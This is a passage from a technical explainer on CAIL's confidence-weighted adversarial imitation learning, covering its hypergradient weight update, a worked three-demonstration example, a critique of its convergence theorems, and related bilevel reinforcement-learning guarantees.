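$$\begin{aligned}\theta'_{\tau+1}&=\theta_\tau-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_\tau)\\ \beta_{\tau+1}&=\beta_\tau-\alpha\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}(\theta'_{\tau+1})\\ \theta_{\tau+1}&=\theta_\tau-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1})\end{aligned}$$

The 1,000 weight updates now take 2,000 steps. The shortcut can bias the weights, because one step shows only the immediate effect of changing them. Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorems are about this version.

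The equations use $\theta$ for both networks, but the ranking loss depends only on the discriminator. A program therefore needs to pseudo-update only the discriminator, and it can train the policy once, at the end of the iteration. The following pseudocode combines CAIL's three updates with the policy step from AIRL.

```
Inputs:
  demonstrations, with weight β = 1 for every state-action pair
  ranked set: a few demonstrations in order of true return
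  discriminator parameters θ, policy π, learning rates μ and α

Repeat:
  1. Run π in the environment. Store its state-action pairs as P.
  2. Draw a minibatch M of demonstration pairs.
  3. Pseudo-update:  θ' = θ − μ ∇θ L_in(θ, β; M, P)
     Keep the dependence of θ' on β for differentiation.
  4. Score each ranked demonstration with the reward from θ'.
     Compute the ranking loss L_out(θ').
  5. Weight update:  β = β − α ∇β L_out(θ')   for the pairs in M
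     Set negative weights to 0. Rescale all weights to mean 1.
  6. Discard θ'.
  7. Real update:    θ = θ − μ ∇θ L_in(θ, β; M, P)
     Treat β as a constant.
  8. Policy step: give each pair in P the reward log D − log(1 − D),
     using the updated θ. Update π to increase the discounted sum.
```

Steps 3 and 7 use the same minibatch and the same policy data, so they differ only in the weights. Setting negative weights to zero is an addition to CAIL's equations. Fu and colleagues allow any policy optimization method in step 8, and CAIL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

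The ranked demonstrations must pass through the discriminator in every iteration. The ten demonstrations on Reacher contain 500 state-action pairs in total. On Ant, the total can reach 10,000 because a demonstration may last 1,000 steps.

### The hypergradient for one sample

Automatic differentiation software can compute step 5 without further help, but the formula behind it is short and shows what the weights respond to. Take a minibatch of $n$ demonstration pairs, and call each pair a sample. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of sample $i$'s unweighted term in the inner loss, including the factor $1/n$ from averaging, and let $g_\pi$ be the gradient of the term for the policy's data. The pseudo-update is then

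$$\theta'(\beta)=\theta-\mu\Big(\sum_i\beta_i g_i+g_\pi\Big).$$

The weight $\beta_i$ appears once, as a multiplier of $g_i$. Raising it by a small amount therefore moves $\theta'$ by $-\mu g_i$ times that amount. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mu\;g_{\text{out}}\cdot g_i,\qquad g_{\text{out}}=\nabla_{\theta'}L_{\text{out}}(\theta').$$

The weight update subtracts $\alpha$ times this one-step hypergradient, so $\beta_i$ changes by $+\alpha\mu\,g_{\text{out}}\cdot g_i$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the sample also lowers the ranking loss, and the sample's weight increases. If they point in opposite directions, the step raises the ranking loss, and the weight decreases. If they are orthogonal, the weight does not change.

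The learning rates appear in this change only as a product. On Ant, Zhang and colleagues found stable performance with $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 100 and $\mu$ from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The upper limit for $\alpha$ is less extreme than it looks because $\alpha$ is multiplied by $\mu$. With $\alpha=100$ and $\mu=0.0001$, the factor in front of the dot product is 0.01.

In CAIL both gradients have a specific form. The gradient of $-\log D$ for a demonstration pair is $-(1-D)\nabla f$, where $f$ is the output of AIRL's network. Suppose that $f$ also serves as the learned reward and that the scores reverse one pair of ranked demonstrations by more than $\epsilon$. The weight of sample $i$ then changes by

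$$\Delta\beta_i=\frac{\alpha\mu}{n}\,(1-D_i)\;\nabla f_i\cdot\big(\nabla\eta'_{\text{better}}-\nabla\eta'_{\text{worse}}\big).$$

The dot product measures whether a step that raises $f$ on the sample would raise the better demonstration's score more than the worse one's. An unranked sample can gain or lose weight this way because the network uses the same parameters for all its inputs. The factor $1-D_i$ weakens the effect for samples that the discriminator already confidently recognizes. At $D_i=0.99$, a sample's weight moves 50 times more slowly than at $D_i=0.5$, however relevant the sample is to the ranking. $D_i$ can be this high when the policy rarely visits the part of the task where the sample lies.

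The ranked set enters the formula only through $g_{\text{out}}$, a vector shared by all samples, so ranking errors are harmless if they don't change its direction. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, prove that the direction is unchanged on average in image classification when label errors are uniformly random and the outer loss is symmetric, meaning that its values over all possible labels add up to a constant. CAIL's hinge loss is not symmetric, because outside its rounded part, a pair's losses under the right and wrong labels add up to the size of the gap rather than to a constant. A correctly scored pair has no gradient if its label is correct, but if the rater swapped the two, the loss pushes the scores toward the wrong order at full slope.

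### An example with three demonstrations

Suppose each demonstration is a single state-action pair with two features, such as progress toward the platform and sideways movement. The demonstrations are $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(0.2,1)$. The rater has placed A above B and has not ranked C. The discriminator is logistic,

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}},$$

which is AIRL's formula with $f=\theta\cdot x$ and the policy's action probability fixed at 1. Its parameters start at $(0,0)$ and all weights at 1. The policy has produced one sample, at the origin. There $\theta\cdot x$ is zero whatever the parameters are, so that sample contributes no gradient. The learning rates are $\mu=0.6$ and $\alpha=5$.

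At the start $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. With averaging over three demonstrations, each has the inner gradient $-\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.5\,x$, or $-x/6$. The three add up to $(-0.2,-0.333)$, and the pseudo-update moves the parameters to

$$\theta'=(0,0)-0.6\,(-0.2,-0.333)=(0.12,\,0.20).$$

A now scores 0.12 and B scores 0.20, so the pair is in the wrong order by 0.08. B scores higher because C, which has almost the same features as B, raises the second parameter. The hinge has slope −1 here, so the outer gradient is $B-A$, or $(-1,1)$.

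| | A (ranked higher) | B (ranked lower) | C (unranked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner gradient | (−0.167, 0) | (0, −0.167) | (−0.033, −0.167) |
| Dot product with (−1, 1) | 0.167 | −0.167 | −0.133 |
| Hypergradient | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| New weight | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The real update starts again from $(0,0)$ with the new weights:

$$\theta=0.1\,\big(1.5A+0.5B+0.6C\big)=(0.162,\,0.11).$$

A scores 0.162 and B scores 0.11, so they are ranked correctly. Without the weight update, the real step would have repeated the pseudo-update and its error.

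C lost weight because it resembles B. This is sensible if sideways movement is a fault, but if C had to move sideways to avoid an obstacle, the method has lowered the weight of a good demonstration. It cannot distinguish these cases using only the comparison between A and B.

On the next iteration, the pseudo-update moves the parameters to about $(0.311, 0.213)$. A leads by 0.098, far more than $\epsilon$, so the outer gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. B's weight stays at half its original value, although A is better and nothing in the data supports B.

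If $\alpha$ is below about 3, the new weights are too close to 1 to reverse the order in a single iteration, so reversing it takes more iterations. If $\alpha$ is above 10, B's weight becomes negative.

### The exact hypergradient

The one-step rule measures what a sample does to the ranking after one training step. The exact hypergradient measures its effect after training has converged. At a minimum of the inner loss, the inner gradient is zero, and it must still be zero at the new minimum after a small change in $\beta_i$. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the inner loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $\theta$, which describes how the loss curves. Raising $\beta_i$ by a small amount $d\beta_i$ adds $g_i\,d\beta_i$ to the gradient, and the parameters must move by a $d\theta^*$ that cancels it: $H\,d\theta^*+g_i\,d\beta_i=0$. Solving for the movement and applying the chain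 rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial\beta_i}=-\,g_{\text{out}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The inverse Hessian replaces $\mu$. Ivanova and Ablin (2023) explain in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* that the formula still measures alignment between the two gradients, but with a dot product that accounts for curvature. Their derivation requires a strongly convex inner loss, one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has exactly one minimum and an invertible Hessian, but neural network losses don't meet this condition.

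Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use the same expression to estimate how a training example affects a model's loss on a test example. They interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training data, so a sample has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that the other samples hardly constrain. On a logistic model for handwritten digits, the formula closely predicted how the test loss changed when they removed a training image and retrained.

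They also show that without the matrix, in a model that distinguishes ones from sevens, every training image of a seven appears to help with a test image of a seven, and every image of a one appears to hurt. In fact, many of the harmful images were sevens. The error arises because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images isn't either, and only the labels determine the sign of the estimated effect. The one-step rule omits the same matrix, so it can make the same kind of error when the features of all the demonstrations overlap.

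The three demonstrations show the effect on a small scale. At $(0,0)$ the Hessian is

$$H=\tfrac{1}{12}\big(AA^\top+BB^\top+CC^\top\big)=\begin{pmatrix}0.087&0.017\\0.017&0.167\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the outer gradient $(-1,1)$, the formula gives −2.16 for A, 1.22 for B and 0.78 for C. The one-step rule gave A and B values of equal magnitude, but here A's is almost twice B's, because B and C together constrain the second parameter while A constrains the first almost alone. These numbers illustrate only the effect of the matrix, since the toy loss has no minimum and the discriminator can always lower it by making its parameters larger.

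Lorraine and colleagues connect the two hypergradients through a series. If $\mu$ is small enough,

$$H^{-1}=\mu\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\mu H)^j,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Keeping only the term for $j=0$ replaces $H^{-1}$ with $\mu I$, which gives the one-step rule. Near a minimum, each further term corresponds to differentiating through one more training step. In the example, the first term supplies 5% of the inverse in the direction where the loss curves least, which lies close to A, and 10% where it curves most. That difference is why the one-step rule undervalues A relative to B. Reaching 90% in the flattest direction takes 45 terms.

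Inverting the Hessian directly is impractical for a discriminator of realistic size. CAIL's network has two hidden layers of 100 units, so the connections between them alone have 10,000 parameters, and the matrix would have more than 100 million entries. The series avoids this because it needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Its memory use does not grow with the number of terms, unlike that of a long pseudo-update. A designer can therefore use an intermediate number of terms, such as ten or twenty.

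This remedy is incomplete in adversarial imitation because the discriminator converges only together with the policy. An exact hypergradient would also have to include how the policy responds to new weights and how its new data then change the discriminator. Neither the Hessian of the discriminator's loss nor the one-step rule, which treats the policy's data as fixed, includes this response.

### Where the rule comes from

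CAIL's weight update comes from supervised learning, where researchers developed it for datasets with wrong labels or very uneven classes. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, look one training step ahead and weight each example by the dot product between its gradient and the gradient on a small, clean validation set. They split this product at each layer into two similarities, one between the layer's inputs and one between the gradients at its output. A training example therefore gains the most weight if the network represents it much like a validation example and it needs the same correction. They estimate that the method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. In CAIL, this extra computation applies only to the discriminator's updates, not to running the policy.

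Their method starts each iteration with all weights at zero, takes one gradient step, sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. In the example above, A would receive all the weight in a single step. This would work badly with CAIL's ranking loss. Once the ranked pairs are in order, the outer gradient is zero, so every weight would be zero too, and the discriminator would have no demonstrations left to learn from. CAIL carries its weights over from one iteration to the next, so they keep their last values when the gradient is zero.

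*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie et al., 2019) derived the three-line update that CAIL uses. Its outer variables are the parameters of a small network with one hidden layer, which takes an example's current loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network persists between iterations, so what it learns from one minibatch applies to the next. Shu and colleagues argue that this makes the weights more stable than in the 2018 method.

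CAIL stores a separate weight for each state-action pair instead of computing weights with a network. Apart from rescaling, a weight stays the same until a minibatch contains its pair. A weighting network that took the state and action as input would give similar pairs similar weights and leave fewer unknowns to determine from the ranking. Meta-Weight-Net's input, the example's loss, would suit imitation less well, because $-\log D$ depends on which states the current policy visits as well as on the quality of the demonstration.

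*MetaOPD* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to distillation, in which a small language model learns from a larger one. A network assigns a weight to each token of the small model's answers, and the outer loss is the small model's error on reference solutions after a trial step. Compared with equal weights, this raised average accuracy by about two percentage points for small models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

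### Effects of normalization and Adam

The derivation above leaves out two features of CAIL's implementation. The first is the rescaling of the weights to mean 1. Wang, Dong and colleagues show that when the program differentiates through this rescaling, a raw weight rises only if the sample's alignment with the outer gradient exceeds the weighted average. A sample that helps the ranking a little can therefore still lose weight. In the three-demonstration example, the average hypergradient is 0.027. Subtracting it from each value gives new weights of 1.63, 0.63 and 0.73, which already have mean 1. The real step then leads to $(0.178, 0.137)$, and A is again ahead.

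Zhang and colleagues train the networks with Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and the weights with plain gradient descent. Their equations, however, assume plain gradient descent for both, so a plain pseudo-update differs from the step the discriminator will take. MetaOPD avoids this mismatch by using the optimizer's current state in the pseudo-update, without changing that state, and differentiating through the full update rule. The optimizer's scaling then applies to the outer gradient before the dot product with each sample's gradient.

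On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. In the example, both parameters would move by the same amount, and A and B would tie. The ranking loss still has a slope at a tie, but small changes in the weights would barely alter the step, so the hypergradient would be close to zero. Taking a few ordinary training steps before the first weight update avoids this problem by giving Adam a history of gradients.

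## What the convergence theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about the one-step version of CAIL and conclude from them that the weights converge to the optimal ones under mild assumptions. The first theorem is that the outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next, and the second is that the hypergradient approaches zero as the number of iterations grows. Both proofs use only basic calculus. However, the first theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion, and the second theorem would hold even if CAIL never changed the weights.

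### Theorem 1: the outer loss never rises

The first theorem has three assumptions. The outer loss is Lipschitz-smooth in the network parameters, which means that its gradient changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance moved. At every iteration, the gradients of the two losses agree in the sense that

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})^\top\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1})\;\ge\;C\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1})\big\|^2$$

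for some constant $C\ge 0$. Finally, the learning rate of the networks satisfies $\mu\le 2C/L$. The conclusion is that $L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})\le L_{\text{out}}(\theta_\tau)$ at every iteration. In practice $C$ has to be positive, because $C=0$ leaves no room for any step at all.

The proof depends almost entirely on the inequality. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step also lowers the outer loss, and the limit on $\mu$ keeps the step from overshooting. Zhang and colleagues remark that the gradients should point in similar directions, but they do not prove that CAIL's weight update makes them do so. Their argument never uses the rule that produced $\beta_{\tau+1}$, so the theorem would also apply to random weights in any run where the inequality held.

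If the inequality fails, the proof in the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* keeps the parameters unchanged, so the outer loss trivially stays the same. CAIL's three update equations contain no such rule and take the inner step every time. The theorem therefore applies to a different algorithm, which compares the gradients after each real update and undoes the update if they disagree. The theorem would also hold for a run that undoes every update.

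CAIL's weight update does push the gradients toward agreement. In the notation of the hypergradient formula, where $g_i$ is the inner gradient of sample $i$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ is the outer gradient after the trial step,

$$g_{\text{out}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1})=g_{\text{out}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_\tau)+\alpha\mu\sum_i\big(g_{\text{out}}\cdot g_i\big)^2.$$

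The last term is never negative, so new weights always improve the agreement, but they may not improve it enough. In the example with three demonstrations, the dot product rises from −0.133 to 0.087 with $\alpha=5$. With $\alpha=1$ it would reach only −0.089, and the training step would still make the ranking worse.

Ren and colleagues avoid this problem because their weights start from zero in every iteration. The first term on the right then disappears, leaving only a sum of squares, so the weighting rule itself guarantees the agreement that CAIL's theorem assumes. They also show that, if the training set contains the validation examples, the validation loss falls in expectation unless its gradient is already zero. The validation gradient is the average of those examples' gradients, so at least one of them must point in a similar direction to the average. CAIL's ranking loss is not an average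 of terms from the imitation loss, so there may be no demonstration pair whose gradient points in a similar direction to the ranking loss's gradient.

Their proof mistakenly bounds the squared length of a sum of $n$ vectors by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, omitting a factor of $n$. Restoring the factor lowers their limit on the learning rate from $2n/(L\sigma^2)$ to $2/(L\sigma^2)$, but the rest of the argument still holds. Here $n$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ is the largest possible gradient length.

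### A gradient at the wrong point

CAIL's first proof also contains an error, though a harmless one. It rests on a standard property of smooth functions. For any two points $x$ and $y$,

$$F(y)\le F(x)+\nabla F(x)^\top(y-x)+\tfrac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues apply it to the outer loss with $x=\theta_\tau$ and $y=\theta_{\tau+1}$, which gives a bound containing the gradient at the old point $\theta_\tau$. In the next line they use the gradient at the new point $\theta_{\tau+1}$, as their assumption requires, but they do not justify the switch.

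One way to repair the proof is to account for the error from switching gradients. The two gradients differ by at most $L$ times the length of the step, which adds $L\mu^2\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}\|^2$ to the bound. The bound then guarantees a decrease in the outer loss only if $\mu\le 2C/(3L)$, which is one third of the original limit.

A better repair costs nothing. The function $-L_{\text{out}}$ is as smooth as $L_{\text{out}}$, so the property also holds for it, this time with $x=\theta_{\tau+1}$ and $y=\theta_\tau$. Since $\theta_\tau-\theta_{\tau+1}=\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}$, rearranging gives

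$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})-L_{\text{out}}(\theta_\tau)\le-\mu\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})^\top\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}+\tfrac{L\mu^2}{2}\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}\|^2\le-\Big(\mu C-\tfrac{L\mu^2}{2}\Big)\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

The proof requires this line, which keeps the original limit of $2C/L$. The main claim of Theorem 1 is therefore correct for the algorithm that undoes bad updates. A side claim is less secure because the theorem lists a zero weight gradient as a case where the outer loss stays the same, but the proof treats a zero gradient with respect to the network parameters.

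### A conflict with the ranking loss

CAIL's outer loss can violate the agreement condition. Suppose a training step puts every ranked pair in the correct order by more than $\epsilon$. The hinge is flat there, so the outer gradient at the new point is exactly zero, and so is the left side of the inequality. With a positive $C$, the inequality then fails unless the inner gradient is also zero, which would mean that the discriminator gets no further update from the inner loss.

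An algorithm that undid such steps would lose the progress it had made. In the example with three demonstrations, the real update moves the parameters from $(0,0)$, where A and B tie, to $(0.162, 0.11)$, where A correctly leads. The outer gradient there is zero and the inner gradient is $(-0.27,-0.183)$, so the rule sends the parameters back to $(0,0)$. The next trial step lands on $(0.162, 0.11)$ again, where the weights get no gradient because the order is right. The rule then rejects the real update a second time, so training never gets past its starting point.

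Evaluating the outer gradient at the old point instead would allow the first step, because the loss has a nonzero slope at a tie. After one iteration, however, the ranking would also be correct at the old point, so the slope would be zero and training would stop. The logistic loss avoids this problem because its slope is never exactly zero, but the two gradients must still agree.

The smoothness assumption is also hard to meet, because the hinge's rounded corner is so narrow. According to the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, the second derivative of the penalty is at most $1/(2\epsilon)$, which is 50,000 for the $\epsilon$ in the experiments. In the example, $L$ is this bound times 2, the squared length of $A-B$, so $L = 100{,}000$. Even with $C=1$, the learning rate could then be at most 0.00002, but the example uses 0.6.

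That calculation covers a linear discriminator, but CAIL's discriminator has ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their slope jumps at zero, so the gradient of a demonstration's score can jump when the parameters change, which no finite $L$ allows. Zhang and colleagues state that AIRL's loss and their ranking loss satisfy the smoothness assumptions, but they prove only that the penalty is smooth in the gap between two scores, which doesn't imply smoothness in the network parameters.

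### Theorem 2: the weight gradient shrinks

The second theorem keeps the assumptions of the first and adds some about size. Let $g(\theta,\beta)=\theta-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta,\beta)$ be the parameters after the trial step. The outer loss at $g(\theta,\beta)$ is Lipschitz-smooth in $\beta$ with constant $L_1$. The gradients of both losses have length at most $\sigma$, and the mixed derivative $\nabla_\beta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}$, which measures how the weights change the inner gradient, has size at most $\sigma_1$. Both learning rates depend on the planned number of iterations $T$:

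$$\alpha=\frac{C_1}{\sqrt T}\ \text{ with }\ 0<C_1\le\frac{2}{L_1},\qquad \mu=\frac{C_2}{T}.$$

Zhang and colleagues conclude that

$$\min_{1\le\tau\le T}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}(\theta_\tau)\big\|^2\le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The gradient in this formula is the one-step hypergradient. The minimum means the bound holds for at least one iteration, which need not be the last.

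The proof splits the change in the outer loss over one iteration into two parts. Updating the network parameters can raise the loss by at most $3\mu\sigma^2+\tfrac92L\mu^2\sigma^2$. Updating the weights lowers it by $(\alpha-\tfrac{L_1\alpha^2}{2})\|\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}\|^2$, up to an error of $2\alpha\mu\sigma\sigma_1$. The outer loss cannot fall below zero, so summing over all $T$ iterations shows that the sum of the squared gradients, multiplied by roughly $\alpha$, is at most the initial loss plus the accumulated errors. Because $\mu=C_2/T$, these errors stay below a constant however large $T$ is. Dividing by $T\alpha=C_1\sqrt T$ gives the stated rate.

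The choice $\mu=C_2/T$ is what keeps the errors under control, but it also makes the result empty. Partway through the proof, the chain rule gives a bound on the weight gradient:

$$\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}(g(\theta,\beta))=-\mu\,\big(\nabla_\beta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}\big)^\top\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \big\|\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}\big\|\le\mu\sigma\sigma_1.$$

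Substituting $\mu=C_2/T$ and squaring gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}\big\|^2\le\frac{C_2^2\sigma^2\sigma_1^2}{T^2}.$$

This bound holds at every iteration for any weights that satisfy the size assumptions, and it is far smaller than the theorem's bound. If all the constants are 1 and $T$ is 10,000, the theorem bounds the squared gradient by about 0.01, while the direct bound is 0.00000001. These two lines don't depend on how the weights change, so the stated rate holds even if every weight stays at 1 throughout.

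The three-demonstration example shows why a small gradient is uninformative here. With equal weights and $\mu=0.6$, the squares of the three hypergradients add up to 0.026. With $\mu=0.006$, the trial step still ranks B above A, so the weights need as much correction as before. But the shorter trial step makes each hypergradient a hundred times smaller, and the sum of squares drops to 0.0000026. Dividing the gradient by $\mu$ would remove this effect, but the theorem's bound on the squared gradient would then grow like $T^{1.5}$ and could not establish convergence.

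The same learning rates also prevent the method from learning much. Each inner step has length at most $\mu\sigma$, so over all $T$ iterations the discriminator's parameters travel at most

$$T\cdot\frac{C_2}{T}\cdot\sigma=C_2\sigma.$$

With ten times as many iterations, each step is a tenth as long, so training can't reach a good discriminator that lies farther than $C_2\sigma$ from the starting point, however long it runs. The weights move by at most $\alpha\mu\sigma\sigma_1$ per iteration, or $C_1C_2\sigma\sigma_1/\sqrt T$ in total. If the constants don't depend on $T$, this bound shrinks as $T$ grows, so longer training keeps the weights closer to their initial values.

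Keeping both learning rates fixed would avoid this, but the proof would no longer show convergence, because after division by $T\alpha$ a term of about $3\mu\sigma^2/\alpha$ remains however large $T$ becomes.

Shu and colleagues had proved a theorem of the same form for Meta-Weight-Net, from which CAIL takes its update equations. Their inner learning rate is $k/T$ for a constant $k$. The gradient of their weighting network contains this rate as a factor, so their stated convergence rate would hold even if the network never trained. Their proof accounts for minibatch noise, whereas the CAIL proof treats every gradient as exact, even though its result is stated as an expectation. Shu and colleagues' second theorem, that the gradient of the training loss goes to zero, requires the inner learning rates to have an infinite sum, but $T$ steps of size $k/T$ add up to only $k$.

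Ren and colleagues also report a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, but for the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the network parameters. That gradient does not include the learning rate as a factor, and their learning rate can stay constant, so the same objection does not apply.

### From a small gradient to a good policy

Even a meaningful bound on the gradient would not prove that CAIL finds the optimal weights, because a gradient can be small near a minimum, near a maximum or on a plateau. After Theorem 2, Zhang and colleagues add that the weights converge to those that minimize the outer loss if that loss is convex in $\beta$. Convexity matters here because a convex function is flat only at its minimum.

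The condition holds in the three-demonstration example because the scores are linear in the parameters, the trial parameters are linear in the weights, and the hinge is convex. With a neural network as the discriminator, the scores are not linear in the parameters, and there is no reason to expect convexity. The minimum would also be that of the outer loss after one training step, not after full training. As $\mu$ shrinks, one step changes the ranking less, so almost any weights give a loss close to the one-step minimum.

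Minimizing the outer loss does not necessarily maximize the true return. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as the same when they identify the minimizing weights with $\beta^*$, which they had defined by the expected return, but neither proof uses the return. In the example of the three arm recordings, both theorems' conclusions hold once the outer loss and its gradient reach zero, yet the policy still heads for the obstacle in almost a third of its attempts.

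The proofs also assume one set of parameters $\theta$ and one inner loss, whereas AIRL trains a discriminator and a policy on different losses. If $\theta$ stands for the discriminator alone, the inequalities still hold when the policy's data changes between iterations, because they consider one step at a time and rely only on limits to the step's size. But neither theorem then implies anything about the policy. In a game between two networks, gradient steps can circle a solution without approaching it, and a low outer loss does not rule this out.

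### Guarantees for bilevel reinforcement learning

Since CAIL, researchers have proved stronger convergence results for related problems. In most of these problems, the outer level optimizes reward parameters and the inner level trains a policy on that reward. None of the results covers confidence weights in adversarial imitation, but they show what a meaningful guarantee requires.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) studies an outer objective that measures the policy's behaviour, for example through human preferences between its trajectories. It proves that the squared gradient of this objective, averaged over $T$ outer iterations, falls in proportion to $1/T$. This gradient is evaluated at the fully trained policy, using the exact formula with the inverse Hessian. The formula contains no inner learning rate, so taking smaller inner steps does not by itself shrink the gradient.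 Between outer updates, the algorithm takes $K$ policy steps, and the policy's distance from the optimal policy shrinks geometrically with $K$.

This result needs strong conditions on the inner problem, most importantly the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current value and the best achievable one. The gradient then vanishes only at the optimum, so training can't stall at a poor policy. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that the optimal policy parameters are unique and that the Hessian's eigenvalues stay away from zero, so that its inverse exists. Their analysis assumes exact first and second derivatives, which a robot would have to estimate from noisy trials.

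Whether reinforcement learning satisfies the PL condition is disputed. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier results for common types of policy. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object that those results are not uniform, meaning that no single constant is known to work throughout training. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample. Their policy is smooth, gives every action a positive probability, and has values the model can represent exactly, but it has a point where the gradient is zero and the policy is not optimal.

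Shen and colleagues do without the uniform PL condition by turning the two levels into one. They minimize

$$f(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y),$$

where $x$ stands for the reward parameters, $y$ for the policy and $f$ for the outer objective. The penalty $p$ is the difference between the best possible return under the current reward and the policy's own return. A larger $\lambda$ forces the policy closer to optimal. To reduce the remaining gap tenfold, $\lambda$ has to be about ten times as large, and the number of iterations grows by a similar factor. The method needs no second derivatives, but each iteration requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward.

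Shen and colleagues prove the property that replaces the PL condition, assuming the policy is stored as a table of action probabilities. Their proof requires every state to be a possible starting state, and the guarantee weakens as the least likely starting state becomes less likely. For the convergence theorem, they also assume finitely many states and actions, a regularization term that keeps the policy from becoming fully deterministic, and an environment in which every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. The robot arm task violates several of these assumptions because its positions are continuous, the bottle always starts in nearly the same place, and dropping the bottle ends the attempt.

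Gaur and colleagues allow continuous states and neural network policies. They prove, rather than assume, that the inner problem is well behaved near the starting point. The policy starts as a copy of a fixed reference policy, and the inner loss penalizes it for moving away. If different parameters affect the initial action probabilities in distinguishable ways and the penalty is strong enough, the inner loss curves upward everywhere in a region around the start, so it has a single minimum there.

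To estimate how the minimum of the inner loss responds to a change in the reward, the method trains a second policy on the inner loss plus a small multiple $c$ of the outer loss. The difference between the two policies, divided by $c$, approximates the response without second derivatives. Dividing by a small number would normally magnify the sampling noise, so the method evaluates both policies on the same trajectories, which cancels most of it.

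The number of samples this method needs to bring the expected squared gradient down to order $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for the best earlier rate that Gaur and colleagues list. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. The algorithm checks at every iteration whether the policy is still inside the region, and Gaur and colleagues prove that it stays there with high probability. In CAIL, the comparable check exists only in the proof. The guarantee from Gaur and colleagues holds only for finitely many actions, which excludes an arm that can move at any velocity. It also applies to the best policy within the region, which may not be the best overall.

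Regularization also helps when several policies are equally good for the same reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as an entropy bonus fades, the regularized solutions approach a single policy, the optimal one with the most random actions. This determines which solution the outer level receives. AIRL's reward already contains such a bonus, so for a fixed $f$ its policy problem is regularized too. Limits on the policy's behaviour are harder to include. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses assume an inner problem without constraints, so they would not cover a robot arm that must keep its contact forces below a set limit.

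The result closest to adversarial imitation is a second theorem by Shen and colleagues, in which the inner problem is a zero-sum game between two policies. The penalty is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to its best response to the other, so it is zero exactly when neither can gain by switching. GAIL is also a zero-sum game, although one of its players is a classifier that takes no actions in the environment. AIRL is not zero-sum, because its policy does not simply maximize the discriminator's loss, so the theorem does not apply to CAIL.

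## Keeping joint training stable

The convergence theorems give no practical guidance on how fast the confidence weights should change relative to the networks. CAIL updates both in every iteration, so each weight update relies on a discriminator that has not finished adapting to the previous weights. This lag is small when the weights change slowly, but weights that change quickly can concentrate on a few samples before the discriminator has learned much from the rest.

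### Fast weights end on a few samples

Ivanova and Ablin analyse this problem in supervised learning, where the outer loss is the error on a separate test set. They let both step sizes shrink toward zero, so that the updates become two continuous motions, and compare the extremes. When the weights are much slower than the model's parameters, the parameters stay close to the optimum for the current weights, and any initial distance from it shrinks exponentially. The weights then follow the same path as in exact bilevel optimization, which retrains the model fully before every weight update. Training this way takes a long time.

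For the opposite extreme, suppose the parameters stand still while the weights change. Ivanova and Ablin use mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

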